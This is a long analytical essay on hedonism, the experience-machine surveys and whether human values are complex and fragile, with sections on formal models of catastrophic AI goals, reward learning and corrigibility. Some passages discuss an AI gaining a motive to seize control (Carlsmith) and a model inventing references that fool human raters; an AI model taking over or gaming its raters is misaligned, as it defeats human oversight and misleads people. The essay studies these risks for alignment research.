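In the Monaco version, life outside the machine is that of a rich artist. That life is presumably very pleasant, so a hedonist should leave the machine, and so should someone who values reality. Half the group stayed, so something besides pleasure and reality must have influenced them, possibly status quo bias.

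Another is attachment to particular people. The McConnell Center's *A Response to Experience Machine* (2022) argues that the reversal removes the worry about abandoning people who depend on you. But someone who takes the story seriously has spent their whole life with the people in the machine and will lose them by leaving. Weijers raised this possibility in 2018, and his surveys that year give it some support. Far more people accepted the machine when their family and friends would be gone from reality anyway. The machine offered enhanced copies of these people in both versions, so many participants apparently did not think the copies were good enough while the originals were available. However, reality without friends is also less pleasant, which would push some people towards the machine even if they cared only about how life felt.

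Weijers's 2014 surveys also suggest that status quo bias is only part of the explanation. Removing distractions from Nozick's wording raised the share choosing the machine by 16 percentage points. Asking about a stranger added another 12 points, and splitting the stranger's past between the machine and reality added 12 more. The last change targets the status quo most directly, and it accounts for less than a third of the total increase.

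Even the 55% who chose the machine for Boris may value reality but think a large gain in pleasure is worth more. Rowland argues that many people hold this view, and that it explains why De Brigard's participants were so much keener to avoid prison than Monaco. The two lives must be equally pleasant to test whether people value reality at all. When Rowland made them so, 73 of 81 people chose reality for Boris. Seven of the eight who chose the machine had ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

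The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this study badly flawed because participants could not give the hedonist's answer, that the two lives were equally good. But Rowland had asked them to explain their choices, and only one of the 73 said it made no difference. Participants who thought the lives equally good should also have split about evenly between the two answers. These points meet the objection fairly well, though offering a third option would have been better.

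A harder problem arises from giving people something for nothing. Weijers and Nicholls (2018), in *Nozick's experience machine thought experiment has many problems*, call such costless extras "freebies" and argue that they interfere with people's judgement. Suppose you are 95% sure that only happiness matters, and think there is a 5% chance that contact with reality is worth an extra 10 points. If each life contains 100 points of happiness, their expected values are:

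- Real life: 100 + 0.05 × 10 = 100.5
- Machine life: 100

Someone who is nearly certain that hedonism is true should still choose reality. A 90% vote for reality therefore shows that people give it some weight, but not that they are confident it matters.

The surveys make it hard to believe that everyone wants only pleasure, but they don't clearly show how much most people care about reality. Weijers thinks his version gives no strong evidence for or against theories on which only mental states contribute to well-being. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, still attributes much of the reluctance to plug in to status quo bias and risk aversion. Hindriks and Douven (2018), in *Nozick's experience machine*, found that 29% accepted the machine, while 53% accepted an "experience pill". The pill changes how a person feels without replacing the world they perceive, so some of those who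 refuse the machine seem to object to the false world and not to artificial pleasure. However, a pill is also more familiar than a tank, which may explain some of the difference.

### The case for pleasure alone

Hedonists often accept that people have these intuitions and try to explain them without appealing to the value of reality. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer do this for comparisons of equally pleasant lives. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they argue that a life in reality is morally better than a life in the machine because only the real life contributes to the world, and that people mistake this moral superiority for an advantage to the person living it. In their evolutionary argument against self-interested values, they likewise trace a judgement to a source that has little to do with what is good.

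Participants find it hard to follow instructions in these experiments. In Weijers's test of Nozick's experience machine, 34% of those who refused to plug in disregarded part of the description, for example by worrying that the machine would malfunction. Some said they had responsibilities to others, although the scenario allowed everyone else to plug in too. A 2018 study by the philosopher Guido Löhr found failures of imagination in 46% of the philosophers who chose reality and 39% of the non-philosophers who did.

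One could test the moral explanation by comparing two recluses who help nobody, one who spends his life looking at real mountains and one who spends it looking at an illusion of them. If people still preferred the first life, its contribution to the world could not be the reason.

Explaining away rival intuitions does not show that pleasure is good. For that, hedonists need a positive argument, and the philosopher Neil Sinhababu, in *Naturalistic Arguments for Ethical Hedonism*, offers one that does not depend on intuitions about machines:

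1. A process is reliable to the extent that the beliefs it produces are likely to be true.
2. Introspection reliably produces the belief that pleasure is good.
3. No other process is independently reliable at producing moral beliefs.
4. So pleasure is probably the only good thing.

The first premise is a definition. If a process produces 1,000 beliefs and 954 are true, you should be 95.4% confident in a particular belief from that process when you know nothing else about it.

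Sinhababu supports the second premise by appealing to introspection. He says that you notice pleasure is good when you attend to it, just as you notice that an experience of hearing a sound has a volume. Since introspection is reliable about volume, he argues, we should expect it to be reliable about goodness too. He compares this to Galileo trusting his telescope about the moons of Jupiter because he had found it accurate for distant things on Earth. You can introspect only on your own pleasure, but if it is good because of what pleasure is like, other people's pleasure should be good too.

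Sinhababu supports the third premise with moral disagreement and the evolutionary debunking argument. People have disagreed throughout history about slavery, the treatment of animals and even genocide, so whatever produces most moral beliefs must often produce false ones. He applies the debunking argument to every source of moral belief except introspection. He says "independently" reliable because some methods, such as trusting a teacher, are only as reliable as the moral beliefs one starts with.

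If the argument works, the monist has a principled reason to keep pleasure and distrust the intuition that a world of happy brains lacks something. But even if all three premises are true, they don't show that pleasure is the only good. A lack of reliable evidence that friendship is good doesn't make it probably worthless, just as a broken thermometer doesn't make a room probably cold. To reach his conclusion, Sinhababu needs a presumption against goods for which we lack reliable evidence. He does appeal to simplicity, but to support the further conclusion that pleasure and goodness are the same thing, as water and H2O are.

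The argument from disagreement is also weaker for the things on Frankena's list than for genocide. People in many cultures value those things, and societies that disagreed about whom they could kill may have agreed that friendship and knowledge were good. A hedonist can answer that a shared evolutionary history explains the agreement, but the hedonist's case then depends mostly on the debunking argument.

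### Gloor's objections

Gloor accepts hedonism as a personal life goal but not as an objective truth. His main objection is that "pleasure is good" can mean two things. The first, which almost everyone accepts, is that pleasure is, other things being equal, unobjectionable and something people often come to desire. The second is that people should pursue pleasure with an optimising mindset, that more of it is always better, and that no experience without pleasure is desirable in itself. Introspection can show people what pleasure feels like, but Gloor does not see how it could show them that they should organise their whole lives around it.

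He gives his own preferences as a counterexample. If only his own life were at stake, he would choose a short, easy life over millions of happy years that he first had to work very hard to get. He does work hard for other people and for meaningful relationships. He doubts that he experiences pleasure differently from hedonists, and suspects that they mistake their own reaction to pleasure for a property of pleasure itself.

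Sinhababu could reply that Gloor's preference comes from one of the unreliable processes. But his argument counts disagreement as evidence of unreliability, and careful people who attend to their pleasures disagree about whether they have found a reason to maximise pleasure, which suggests that introspection is unreliable too. He could say that his opponents let other judgements interfere with introspection, but they could say the same about him.

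Gloor also suspects that some hedonists begin by assuming that one moral theory must be right for everyone. Since people's intuitions conflict, a theory that ignores most of them can then seem the most likely to win agreement, and its simplicity becomes attractive. Someone who doesn't share the assumption has no reason to think such a theory exists.

A commenter defended hedonism against Gloor by imagining a world of tables and rocks, where nobody feels anything and nothing seems to matter. The commenter added that accurate beliefs would have no value in a world without feeling, so accuracy cannot be valuable in itself. This is a strong reason to think that value requires conscious experience, but it does not show that only experience has value. Even if friendship matters only when somebody is there to enjoy it, a real friend might still be better than an equally enjoyable fake.

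The commenter had a stronger argument about suffering. A machine that gave its occupants nothing but unbearable pain would be about as bad as anything could be, and the pain seems sufficient to explain why. Gloor answered that suffering and well-being may not be symmetrical, so someone could accept a simple account of what is bad for people and a complicated account of what is good for them.

### Whether pleasure itself is simple

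A hedonist who could answer all these objections would still need a definition of pleasure. Mike Johnson's *Principia Qualia* (2016) suggests there may be a short one. Johnson writes about valence, meaning how good or bad an experience feels. He accepts that valence looks complicated in the brain, where separate circuits handle wanting, liking and learning, but thinks this is because researchers describe it at the wrong level, like someone who describes the air in a room molecule by molecule.

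To find the right level, Johnson assumes that every conscious experience corresponds exactly to some mathematical object. If so, valence should correspond to a property of that object. He looks for a simple property that applies to the whole experience, and guesses that it is symmetry. On this hypothesis, a more symmetrical object means a more pleasant experience, and pain corresponds to the opposite of symmetry.

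If Johnson is right, the goal of maximising pleasure might have a short, exact definition, and many of the puzzles about applying hedonism to computers would have answers. But that would be no reason to think pleasure is the only terminal value. Johnson says that humans are not strictly pleasure maximisers, and suggests that boredom evolved to stop people getting stuck in pleasant states. He has since described himself as a believer in virtue ethics.

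The evidence is thin. Johnson observes that pleasant music tends to have an elegant geometrical structure and that people use "dissonance" almost as a synonym for pain. These analogies are suggestive, but they would probably also appear if people merely happened to like some patterns. The proposal builds on integrated information theory, which tries to measure how conscious a system is from the way its parts share information. Critics object that nobody has derived the theory's formula from its starting assumptions, and that it assigns more consciousness to certain simple networks than to a human brain.

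One reviewer of *Principia Qualia* complained that it moves from symmetry in physics to symmetry in experience without explaining the levels in between. A uniform rock is highly symmetrical, but few people think it is happy. Johnson noticed a related problem himself. Under integrated information theory, consciousness falls rapidly as symmetry increases. To test his theory, he proposes creating more and less symmetrical brain states and asking people how they feel. The reviewer thought that any correlations would mean little without a broader theory of consciousness. Johnson replied that symmetry often appears at several scales at once, which might connect the levels. In 2023 he published a shorter paper with what he considers better tests. His theory of what pleasure is remains a hypothesis with little direct support.

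A committed hedonist can accept everything that Arbital's test shows about powerful maximisers. If the happiest possible world contains no freedom or friendship, she can say that they aren't needed, and that intuitions to the contrary are relics of evolution. The test gives her no reason to change her mind, because its last step relies on the intuitions she rejects. But she can no longer support her theory by pointing out that free people with good friends tend to be happy, since she would give up both for a little more happiness. The test is much more damaging to someone who says they care only about happiness but would refuse that trade.

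## Complex values and fragile values

Suppose the hedonist is wrong and people value a dozen things for their own sake. An AI that pursues only eleven of them might still create a wonderful future, or a worthless one. We can't tell which from the complexity of human values alone, because the outcome depends on their fragility, or how much value is lost when an AI strongly optimises for a description of human values with a small part missing or wrong.

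Something can be complex without being fragile, or the reverse. A ten-digit telephone number is simple, containing only about 33 bits of information, but it is fragile. As the older LessWrong Wiki entry points out, dialling nine digits correctly doesn't connect you to someone 90% similar to your friend. A 12-megapixel photograph is complex, taking up 36 megabytes at three bytes per pixel, but it is robust, since a compressed copy of one or two megabytes looks much the same.

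Robustness also depends on how the description is encoded. One wrong byte in an uncompressed photograph changes the colour of one dot, but one wrong byte in a compressed file can spoil much of the picture, because the computer needs that byte to interpret the ones that follow. The shortest possible specification of human values would have no redundancy, so it would probably break easily too. But that fragility would come from the encoding, and an AI with slightly wrong values needn't contain anything like a damaged file.

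### Futures with one thing missing

Yudkowsky argues for fragility mainly through examples. In *Value is Fragile*, he imagines minds that have nearly all of human values but lack one part:

- A mind without boredom finds one excellent experience and replays it until the end of time.
- A mind that values feelings but not what they are about feels that it has made a great discovery, met the perfect lover and helped a friend, without doing any of these things.
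- A mind that doesn't value conscious experience makes real discoveries, but there is nobody to enjoy them.

He admits he doesn't know whether the last of these is possible. It is also missing from Arbital's example of an incomplete definition of worthwhile happiness.

Yudkowsky argues that an intelligent agent needs to explore, since it might otherwise miss something better, but that most possible agents would explore only as much as was useful and then repeat the best option they had found. Humans get bored and want a steady supply of novelty beyond what useful exploration requires. In the comments on the post, he gives an evolved alien species a medium chance of having something like this desire, and a paperclip maximiser a low chance.

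Yudkowsky thinks that more than one omission would be fatal by itself, but not that every omission would be. He would be happy with a galactic civilisation of strange beings whose pleasures he couldn't begin to understand. His post *In Praise of Boredom* names sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the three most important human qualities. He thinks losing any one of them would destroy most of the future's expected value, but that if aliens had evolved just these few, we might want to be their friends. This is hard to reconcile with his claim that a worthwhile future requires detailed inheritance from human morality. Perhaps he would put little weight on the list, since he calls making one "a fool's errand". But if the list is roughly right, human values are fragile in a few places and fairly robust elsewhere.

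The economist Robin Hanson said he had read all of Yudkowsky's posts and still disagreed with the conclusion. He asked whether the universe had been terribly lucky to produce human-like values. Yudkowsky answered that evolution's path looks lucky only because we judge it by the values it gave us. This answers the question about luck but leaves open how different another species' values could be before we would consider its future worthless.

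### Two goods and ten units

The examples remove a whole value and invite the reader to judge what is left. A small calculation makes it easier to see what the judgement depends on. Suppose there are ten units of resources to divide between friendship and knowledge, and programmers tell an AI only about friendship. The AI will spend everything on friendship. If x is the amount spent on friendship and y the amount spent on knowledge, here are two ways the goods might combine:

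- Square roots: value = √x + √y
- Logarithms: value = ln x + ln y

In both cases, the best plan is to spend five units on each.

| Friendship / knowledge | Square roots | Share of the best | Logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 / 5 | 4.47 | 100% | 3.22 |
| 6 / 4 | 4.45 | 99% | 3.18 |
| 9 / 1 | 4.00 | 89% | 2.20 |
| 9.9 / 0.1 | 3.46 | 77% | −0.01 |
| 10 / 0 | 3.16 | 71% | Falls without limit |

With square roots, an AI that has never heard of knowledge still achieves 71% of the possible value. With logarithms, the value falls without limit as spending on knowledge approaches zero. (The table gives no percentages for logarithms because they would be meaningless. Measuring resources in different units adds a constant to every score.)

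There are only two goods in both cases, so their number can't explain the difference. A longer list may even make omissions less serious. With square roots, an AI that leaves out one good loses about 5% of the value if there are ten goods and about 0.5% if there are a hundred. With logarithms, leaving out one good is ruinous however many there are. But even with square roots, an AI that knows about only one good out of ten achieves just 32% of the possible value, so a long list is a problem for anyone who hopes to give an AI a very short goal.

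The damage also depends on how strongly the AI optimizes. If it starts from an even split and moves only one unit towards friendship, the value hardly changes under either formula. And if friends inevitably teach each other things, so that friendship always brings some knowledge, even the logarithmic value cannot fall below a certain level.

### What formal models show

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell studied a more general version of this problem in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020). They assume that human value depends on a finite list of attributes of the world, and that the agent's goal increases with some of these attributes but ignores at least one. They find conditions under which every such incomplete goal leads to catastrophe. These conditions are essential, since with the square roots above, an incomplete goal loses only 29% of the achievable value.

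In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) ask what can go wrong when training gives an agent an almost correct goal. In their model, humans assign a value f(x) to each state of the world x, and the agent assigns its own value g(x). Researchers can't make g exactly equal to f, but they can guarantee that it is close in some specified sense before they let the agent optimise the world.

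In this model, an optimiser is any rule that shifts probability between states according to a goal and an amount of optimising power, k. When k is zero, the probabilities don't change. Increasing k never lowers the expected score on the goal, and as k grows without limit, nearly all the probability goes to states that score close to the maximum. For example, a Boltzmann optimiser multiplies each state's initial probability by e^(k × g(x)), where g(x) is the state's score, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

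Cross and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that controls two railway switches. If both trains turn, they crash. The agent agrees with humans about three of the four states but gives the crash a perfect score:

| State | Human value | Agent's value |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

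If the four states are equally likely at first, the expected human value is 0.50. A weak Boltzmann optimiser (k = 1) lowers it only to 0.49, because the agent also favours the states that humans like. A weak agent with this goal would therefore look almost harmless. At k = 10, the expected value falls to 0.26 and the chance of a crash is 70%. At k = 100, a crash is practically certain.

The paper calls a goal η-catastrophic if, in the limit of unlimited power, any optimiser pursuing it would bring expected human value down to η or lower, whatever the initial probabilities. If η is the lowest value that humans give to any state, the goal is simply catastrophic. The definition is demanding enough to exclude a goal that ranks a wonderful state and a terrible one joint highest, because some optimisers would choose the wonderful one.

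Cross and colleagues then consider three kinds of guarantee. In their finite framework, the world has a limited number of states, and training ensures that the agent disagrees with humans about at most a fraction β of them. When humans consider no state perfect, a catastrophic goal can satisfy this guarantee if β allows even one mistake. A railway with 20 two-way switches has 1,048,576 states, so ruling out such a goal would require an error rate below about one in a million.

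The result is less severe if humans give some states the perfect score of 1. Provided that they use at least three different scores overall, a catastrophic goal can satisfy the guarantee only if:

β ≥ (number of perfect states + 1) / (number of states)

To rate a worst state above everything else, the agent has to misjudge that state and every perfect state, since any perfect state it judged correctly would be among its favourites. If 100 states out of 1,000 are perfect, that takes 101 mistakes, and an error rate of 10% allows only 100. People who would be fully satisfied with many different outcomes are therefore harder to harm in this way.

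The continuous framework represents a state of the world as a point in a cube. Such a point could record the positions of a fixed number of atoms in a box. Humans and the agent each assign states values that vary smoothly from 0 to 1, with at least one state at each extreme. Training ensures that the two values of a randomly sampled state differ by more than α with probability less than β. However small α and β are, and whatever humans value, some catastrophic goal satisfies this guarantee.

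One example is a copy of human values with a very thin spike added at the state that humans like least, so that the agent likes that state most. (The full proof makes further adjustments.) If the spike takes up less than a thousandth of the possible states, uniform random sampling will miss it more than 999 times out of 1,000. But a powerful optimiser will find the spike because it searches for the highest score.

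This depends on what the guarantee measures. Suppose that g and f never differ by more than ε at any state, including those that nobody would sample. Let b be the state that humans like best and a the one the agent likes best. Then:

f(a) ≥ g(a) − ε ≥ g(b) − ε ≥ f(b) − 2ε

If ε is 0.05, optimising for the agent's goal leaves humans at most 0.1 worse off, no matter how powerful the agent is. The same human values are fragile if "close" means close in nearly all states, but robust if it means close in every state. In *When is Unlimited Optimization Catastrophic?*, an informal account of the paper, Cross notes that a guarantee of closeness in every state would exclude the worst goals, but doubts that anyone could enforce it, because a tiny local change can break it.

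In the attributes framework, training makes the agent care about everything humans care about. Human value and the agent's value both increase with every attribute, and differ only in how they trade attributes off against each other. Cross and colleagues included this case partly in response to Neth, who had praised the 2020 result in a review but pointed out that simplified goals needn't leave anything out.

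The outcome now depends on the Pareto frontier, the set of possible states in which nobody can increase one attribute without reducing another. If the possible states are bounded, an η-catastrophic goal exists exactly when humans value some point on the frontier at η or less. In the paper's example, a restaurant agent's goal includes both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, but weighs them so that the agent serves as many meals as possible and sacrifices satisfaction completely.

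The theorem can also be reassuring. In the example with square roots, every way of spending all ten units is on the frontier, and the worst of them is worth 3.16. So if an AI cares about both goods to any degree, no mistake in the weights can lead to an outcome worth less than about 71% of the best possible value. Outright catastrophe requires a frontier state that humans like less than every other possible state. Such a state is unusual, since it is normally possible to have less of everything. Cross and colleagues give an example of a set of states that contains one, but they call the example "not terribly natural".

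All these results show that a catastrophic goal exists, but not that training is likely to produce one. Cross and colleagues acknowledge this, and also describe the goal with the thin spike as unnatural. Estimating the likelihood requires a probability for each goal that training might produce. Treating simpler goals as more likely does not settle these probabilities, because simplicity depends on the programming language used to describe the goals, and one can choose a language that makes catastrophe as likely or unlikely as one wants.

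The paper ends by recommending AI designs that optimise less, such as quantilisers, which pick an action from the top few per cent instead of the best one. In the example with logarithms, an AI could rank every way of dividing the ten units by how much goes to friendship, then pick at random from the top tenth. Knowledge would then get between zero and one unit, and the average value would be 1.25. That is well below the 3.22 of an even split, and below the 2.61 average of a completely random division, but far better than a loss without limit.

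### Whether small differences are enough

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, doubts that the original examples have much to do with the mistakes a trained AI would make. She thinks it odd to call values "fragile" on the grounds that they can't survive having one component set to zero. Human faces are fragile in that sense too, since a face without a nose looks nothing like a normal one. A person writing down human values from memory might forget boredom, just as a child drawing a face might forget the nose, but software that has learned from many photographs generates faces that nearly always have noses. She says she can't describe a slight difference in values that would be a disaster, and asks whether the worry is that an AI might have a slightly different concept of justice or care a little too much about satisfaction compared with joy.

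Grace's criticism of the examples is fair, because removing boredom entirely is a large change. But a program that generates faces is built to produce typical ones, while an optimiser searches for the highest score, even if the result is atypical. The thin spike is a small error by most measures, and it does no harm until a system searches for the highest score. Her comparison is therefore most convincing for AI systems that act much as people would, and becomes less convincing the more widely a system searches for the best result. Whether a trained system has a goal of this kind, and how accurately it learns what people value, are separate questions.

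Grace also argues that "human values" are a region and not a point. People would probably still disagree with one another after much reflection, and one person might reach different conclusions depending on how the reflection went. If an AI's values fall within that region, she sees no reason to expect a worse future than other people would choose. Nobody knows how close to human values an AI has to get.

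Human values may themselves differ greatly from person to person, however. A passage quoted in AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from variance in human values* compares classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, with negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering. The two groups have similar brains, write on the same blogs and think in similar ways. Yet if each could optimise the universe without limit, the classical utilitarians would fill it with bliss and the negative utilitarians would prefer it empty. In 2009, a commenter on Yudkowsky's post similarly worried that a future based on human morality in general might still horrify him. A reply suggested that the horror might not last very long. Grace accepts that a future under someone else's values could be much worse than one under your own, but adds that this would be a problem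 with or without AI.

Carlsmith (2024), in *Value fragility and AI takeover*, separates several claims that this debate tends to combine. He defines value fragility as a relation between any two slightly different sets of values, in which a future intensely optimised for one is worth little according to the other. Whether people's values converge on reflection is a separate question. Two people with different temperaments might reach the same values through reflection, even if any remaining difference would have been disastrous. They might also end up with different values and still be content with each other's futures.

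Carlsmith also suspects that the paperclip example makes fragility look more obvious than it is. Paperclips have almost nothing to do with what people want, so even a half-hearted attempt to make more of them contributes little of human value. A better example of a near miss is an AI that tries to be helpful, harmless and honest but understands these words slightly wrongly. In most situations it would do much the same as an AI that understood them correctly. He thinks it would take fairly extreme optimisation to make their behaviour diverge, and he leaves open how extreme. An AI might also get 99% of what it wants from a small amount of resources, which would give it much less reason to optimise to extremes.

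Some people expect the danger to shrink if many agents shape the future. A commenter in 2009 agreed with Yudkowsky that relentless optimisation of a badly chosen goal would make the universe dull, but thought this could happen only if one agent gained an overwhelming advantage over the others. Carlsmith has often met this intuition but hasn't found a strong argument for it. The agents might bargain, settle on a single combined goal, and pursue it as hard as one agent would. And if none of them shares your values, it isn't clear why having more of them should help.

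Fragility may also give an AI a stronger motive to seize control. If its values are fragile in the same way as ours, a future run by humans may be worth very little to it. Carlsmith thinks this matters most when a takeover would be difficult and risky, because the AI then has to weigh the attempt against what it would get by cooperating. Credible promises to share power could make cooperation more attractive. If a takeover would be easy, he thinks the basic argument for expecting one doesn't need fragility.

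### Worthless, or merely far from the best

When Yudkowsky calls value fragile, he means that small changes can leave a future with almost nothing of worth. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) defends a different claim, that most futures will fall far short of the best one humanity could achieve, even if they contain a great deal of value. It calls a future "mostly great" if it is at least half as good as the best feasible one, where extinction counts as zero. By this definition, a future falls short if you would rather take a 50–50 gamble between the best feasible future and extinction than accept that future for certain.

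Moorhouse and MacAskill's test case is a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live happily and freely, without war or environmental destruction. They concede that this future seems wonderful and that it isn't obvious why anyone should prefer the gamble. But they list many ways it could contain a serious moral mistake that its inhabitants don't notice. For example, it might treat conscious software as property, or its people might replace themselves with blissful "happiness machines". Replacing themselves would lose nearly all of the future's value if friendship and knowledge matter in themselves, but if only experience matters, that loss might come from refusing to build the machines.

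They suggest that the value of the future may be a product of several factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity. In their toy model, each factor is an independent random number between 0 and 1. With five factors, the expected value of the future is about 0.03, although each factor averages 0.5. A future at the 99.9th percentile scores about 0.48. If that counts as the best feasible future, only about 1.5% of futures are mostly great.

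These numbers depend heavily on the decision to multiply the five factors. If the value of the future were their average instead, about 69% of futures would be mostly great by the same test. The toy model therefore illustrates what fragility would look like but can't show that values are fragile. To show that, we would have to know how the goods combine, as in the example with ten units.

Moorhouse and MacAskill offer a more general argument that doesn't rely on multiplication. They divide moral views into "easygoing" ones, which regard many futures as close to the best, and "fussy" ones, which don't, and argue that most plausible views are fussy:

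- If value grows in proportion to resources, a mostly great future has to use most of the resources within reach, and use them in almost exactly the best way. There are about 20 billion galaxies that humanity could affect, so an ideal civilisation confined to the Milky Way would achieve only one part in 20 billion of what was possible.
- If the total value of the universe has an upper limit, humanity's contribution is probably so small a part of the total that value is still roughly proportional to resources.
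- If the limit applies only to the difference humanity makes, and good and bad things count separately, one civilisation can come close to the limit on good things. But a tiny proportion of bad things spread over billions of galaxies can cancel out much of that.
- If good and bad things count together before the limit applies, the view probably is easygoing, but then a tiny change in the balance between them can turn a future no better than extinction into a near-perfect one.

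They don't claim to have ruled out every easygoing view, and someone who finds the common-sense utopia almost as good as possible may take that as evidence against the fussy ones. But the list counts against treating complexity and fragility as one idea. Classical utilitarianism is about as simple as a moral theory can be, and it is also one of the fussiest. Happiness is the only thing it counts as good, yet by its standard nearly any future would be a failure if people used the galaxies for something slightly less efficient at producing happiness.

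A narrow target can still be a likely outcome. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), the next essay in the same series, points out that very few ways of shaping metal produce a machine that can fly, yet aircraft are common because engineers set out to build them.

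## What the claim implies when AI systems learn values from data

Engineers can have an AI learn human values from people instead of writing those values down. The complexity thesis barely applies to this approach, because the thesis concerns an AI that gets no further information from humans once it is built. An earlier summary on Arbital lists two alternatives to a simple hand-written goal, namely a rule that learns complicated classifications from labelled examples and an AI that models humans to learn what they want.

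Developers train today's language models on text and human feedback, so the thesis doesn't directly apply to them. The complexity of human values implies that these models are hard to align only if one adds premises about learning. Defenders usually add either that the data leave important distinctions unresolved or that a system can model human values accurately without acting on them.

### What the data can settle

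The most common kind of value learning starts from comparisons. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, describe how it turns people's preferences into a score for an AI to maximise. People look at two responses from a language model and pick the better one. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to give each response a score r that predicts these choices, then adjust the language model so that it produces responses with high scores. A standard formula connects scores and choices:

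P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If the scores are equal, the predicted chance is 50%. If A scores 3 points more, it is 95%.

When an AI system learns values from data, nobody has to describe what makes a response good, so the length of the description is not an obstacle in itself. Suppose an exact specification of someone's values takes 1,000 bytes, or 8,000 bits. In principle, 8,000 yes-or-no answers could identify it, because a well-chosen question can halve the number of remaining possibilities. Real answers provide less information than that, but the number needed is not hopeless.

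Which comparisons people make matters more than how many they make. Suppose the true score is a × helpfulness + b × honesty, and the two responses in every pair happen to be equally honest. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so the honesty terms cancel. The choices then fit b = 10, b = 0 and b = −10 equally well, and a million more such pairs would not show which is right. Arbital raises this worry about its 1,000-byte example, where the data might leave 50 bytes ambiguous. Fifty bytes are 400 bits, so more than 10¹²⁰ specifications would fit the AI's data.

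The problem may be smaller than that number suggests, because many of those specifications might lead to much the same behaviour. How much the rest matter depends on how fragile human values are. A trained system also doesn't fill gaps at random. A language model, for example, has usually processed a vast amount of human writing before it is trained on any comparisons, and that writing presents honesty as good.

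A different problem arises when raters make mistakes. If an AI research assistant sometimes invents a reference, raters who don't look it up may prefer the answer that includes it. "Give people what they value" and "give people what they rate highly" recommend the same answers when raters judge correctly, but when raters are fooled, the data favour the second goal, and more comparisons from the same raters will reinforce it. This could happen even if pleasure were the only terminal value, since raters can mistake a polite smile for enjoyment.

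### Knowing what people value and acting on it

The other premise is that what a system represents can differ from what it pursues. MIRI's 2017 research agenda, which Matthew Barnett (2023) quotes in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, compares this to evolution. People who learn that natural selection "intended" sexual pleasure only for reproduction do not suddenly find contraception abhorrent. An AI might likewise understand what its developers intended and go on doing something else.

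This premise does not depend on complexity, because an AI could also understand a simple goal without pursuing it. Defenders can say that complexity makes the problem worse, since there are more ways to get a complex goal slightly wrong. That is plausible, but then they need fragility to explain why a slightly wrong goal would be so bad.

The argument that an AI is unlikely to hit on human values by chance doesn't depend on those values being complex. If each extra bit in a goal's description halves its probability, a goal that takes only 100 bits to describe has a probability of about 1 in 10³⁰. One LessWrong commenter pointed out that the conclusion of a similar argument follows even if human values are much simpler than people think.

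### A cheeseburger and some pink cars

One version of the argument doesn't depend on any view about what people value for its own sake. In the discussion of Wei Dai's doubts about complex values, someone asked him to consider an AI that makes a cheeseburger instead of one that takes over the world. The customer wants it to respect some unspoken wishes, such as that it not burn the world with nanotechnology or kill the neighbour's dog for meat. The commenter suggested that this machine would need to know a lot about humans, not just about cheeseburgers.

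Dai wasn't convinced, and suggested a utility function that penalises anything consequential crossing a geographical boundary, except a cheeseburger. He added that when people can't think of a simple goal for some job, that is only weak evidence that none exists, because an enormous number of goals are short enough to write by hand.

The boundary is a clever idea that would do a lot to protect the rest of the world, but much of the difficulty now lies in defining "consequential". Heat, smoke and radio signals all cross the boundary, and someone has to decide how much of each is acceptable. The neighbour's dog might wander inside. The cheeseburger is exempt from the penalty, so nothing in the goal stops the machine from poisoning it. A programmer could fix each of these problems, but would be back to adding exceptions one at a time.

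A request to paint all the cars pink could also go wrong in many ways. The familiar worry is that an AI might fill the galaxies with pink cars, but it might also make smaller mistakes, such as painting the windscreens or painting a car while its owner objects. Even "pause" can be hard to specify, since a machine carrying a piano downstairs should not respond by letting go. The Arbital reply that introduced the pink cars also raises the problem of how to tell an AI to pause safely when someone presses the pause button.

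A hedonist, a pluralist and someone who has never thought about moral philosophy would all object to having their windscreen painted. To avoid doing this, an AI needs to know a lot about what people object to, including objections that come from habit, law or irritation. It needs this knowledge whichever theory of terminal values is correct. Dai thought that what he really wants might be less complex than the information an AI needs to do a job while leaving the rest of the world unchanged.

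These examples give a good reason to have AI systems learn about people, even for modest tasks, but no reason to think people have many terminal values. They also don't show that the learning will be difficult. Most people object to poisoned food and painted windscreens, so there is plenty of data to learn from.

### Goals that nobody can take back

A commenter on Arbital thinks people are clearly not ready to commit irrevocably to a concrete goal, or even to a good enough approximation of one. The commenter also asks whether different degrees of unreadiness call for different policies.

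People who disagree about how complex human values are might still make the same decision about when to lock in an AI system's goal. Suppose that locking in the wrong goal would lose the entire value of the future, while waiting ten years would lose a thousandth of that value and reveal the right goal. Locking in a goal today then makes sense only if the chance of being wrong is below 0.1%. A hedonist who is 95% sure of her theory should therefore wait, and so should a pluralist who is 60% sure of his list of values.

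Dai argued that complexity could still affect longer-term plans. Another LessWrong contributor had told him that if values are simple but nobody knows it, people's knowledge of their values is still complicated, and that knowledge is what they have to give to an AI. Dai answered that someone who expects the final answer to be complex can rule out any plan that ends with writing it into an AI by hand, while someone who thinks it may be simple has some chance of finding it in the next few decades and writing it in then. This difference affects which research looks promising more than what anyone should build now.

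Postponing decisions about humanity's distant future is also not enough if small tasks are already dangerous, as the reply about pink cars suggests they may be. An AI assigned to paint cars could do irreversible damage before those decisions are made.

Whether human values are complex or simple, developers have reason to keep an AI's goal open to correction. Arbital says that complex and fragile values require a way to recover from errors, because a single subtle mistake could be catastrophic. It adds that an intelligent agent must be "corrigible", meaning its own preferences must lead it to accept people's attempts to modify it. Developers who believed in one simple terminal value would also need a corrigible AI, in case they had described that value badly.

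### Whether language models changed the argument

Barnett's 2023 argument was about GPT-4, which is now several generations old. People were impressed that it usually did what users meant and gave sensible answers to ethical questions. Some said this showed that Yudkowsky and his colleagues at MIRI had been wrong to expect AI to struggle with human values. MIRI's side answered that the hard problem had always been getting an AI to care about human values, not getting it to understand them.

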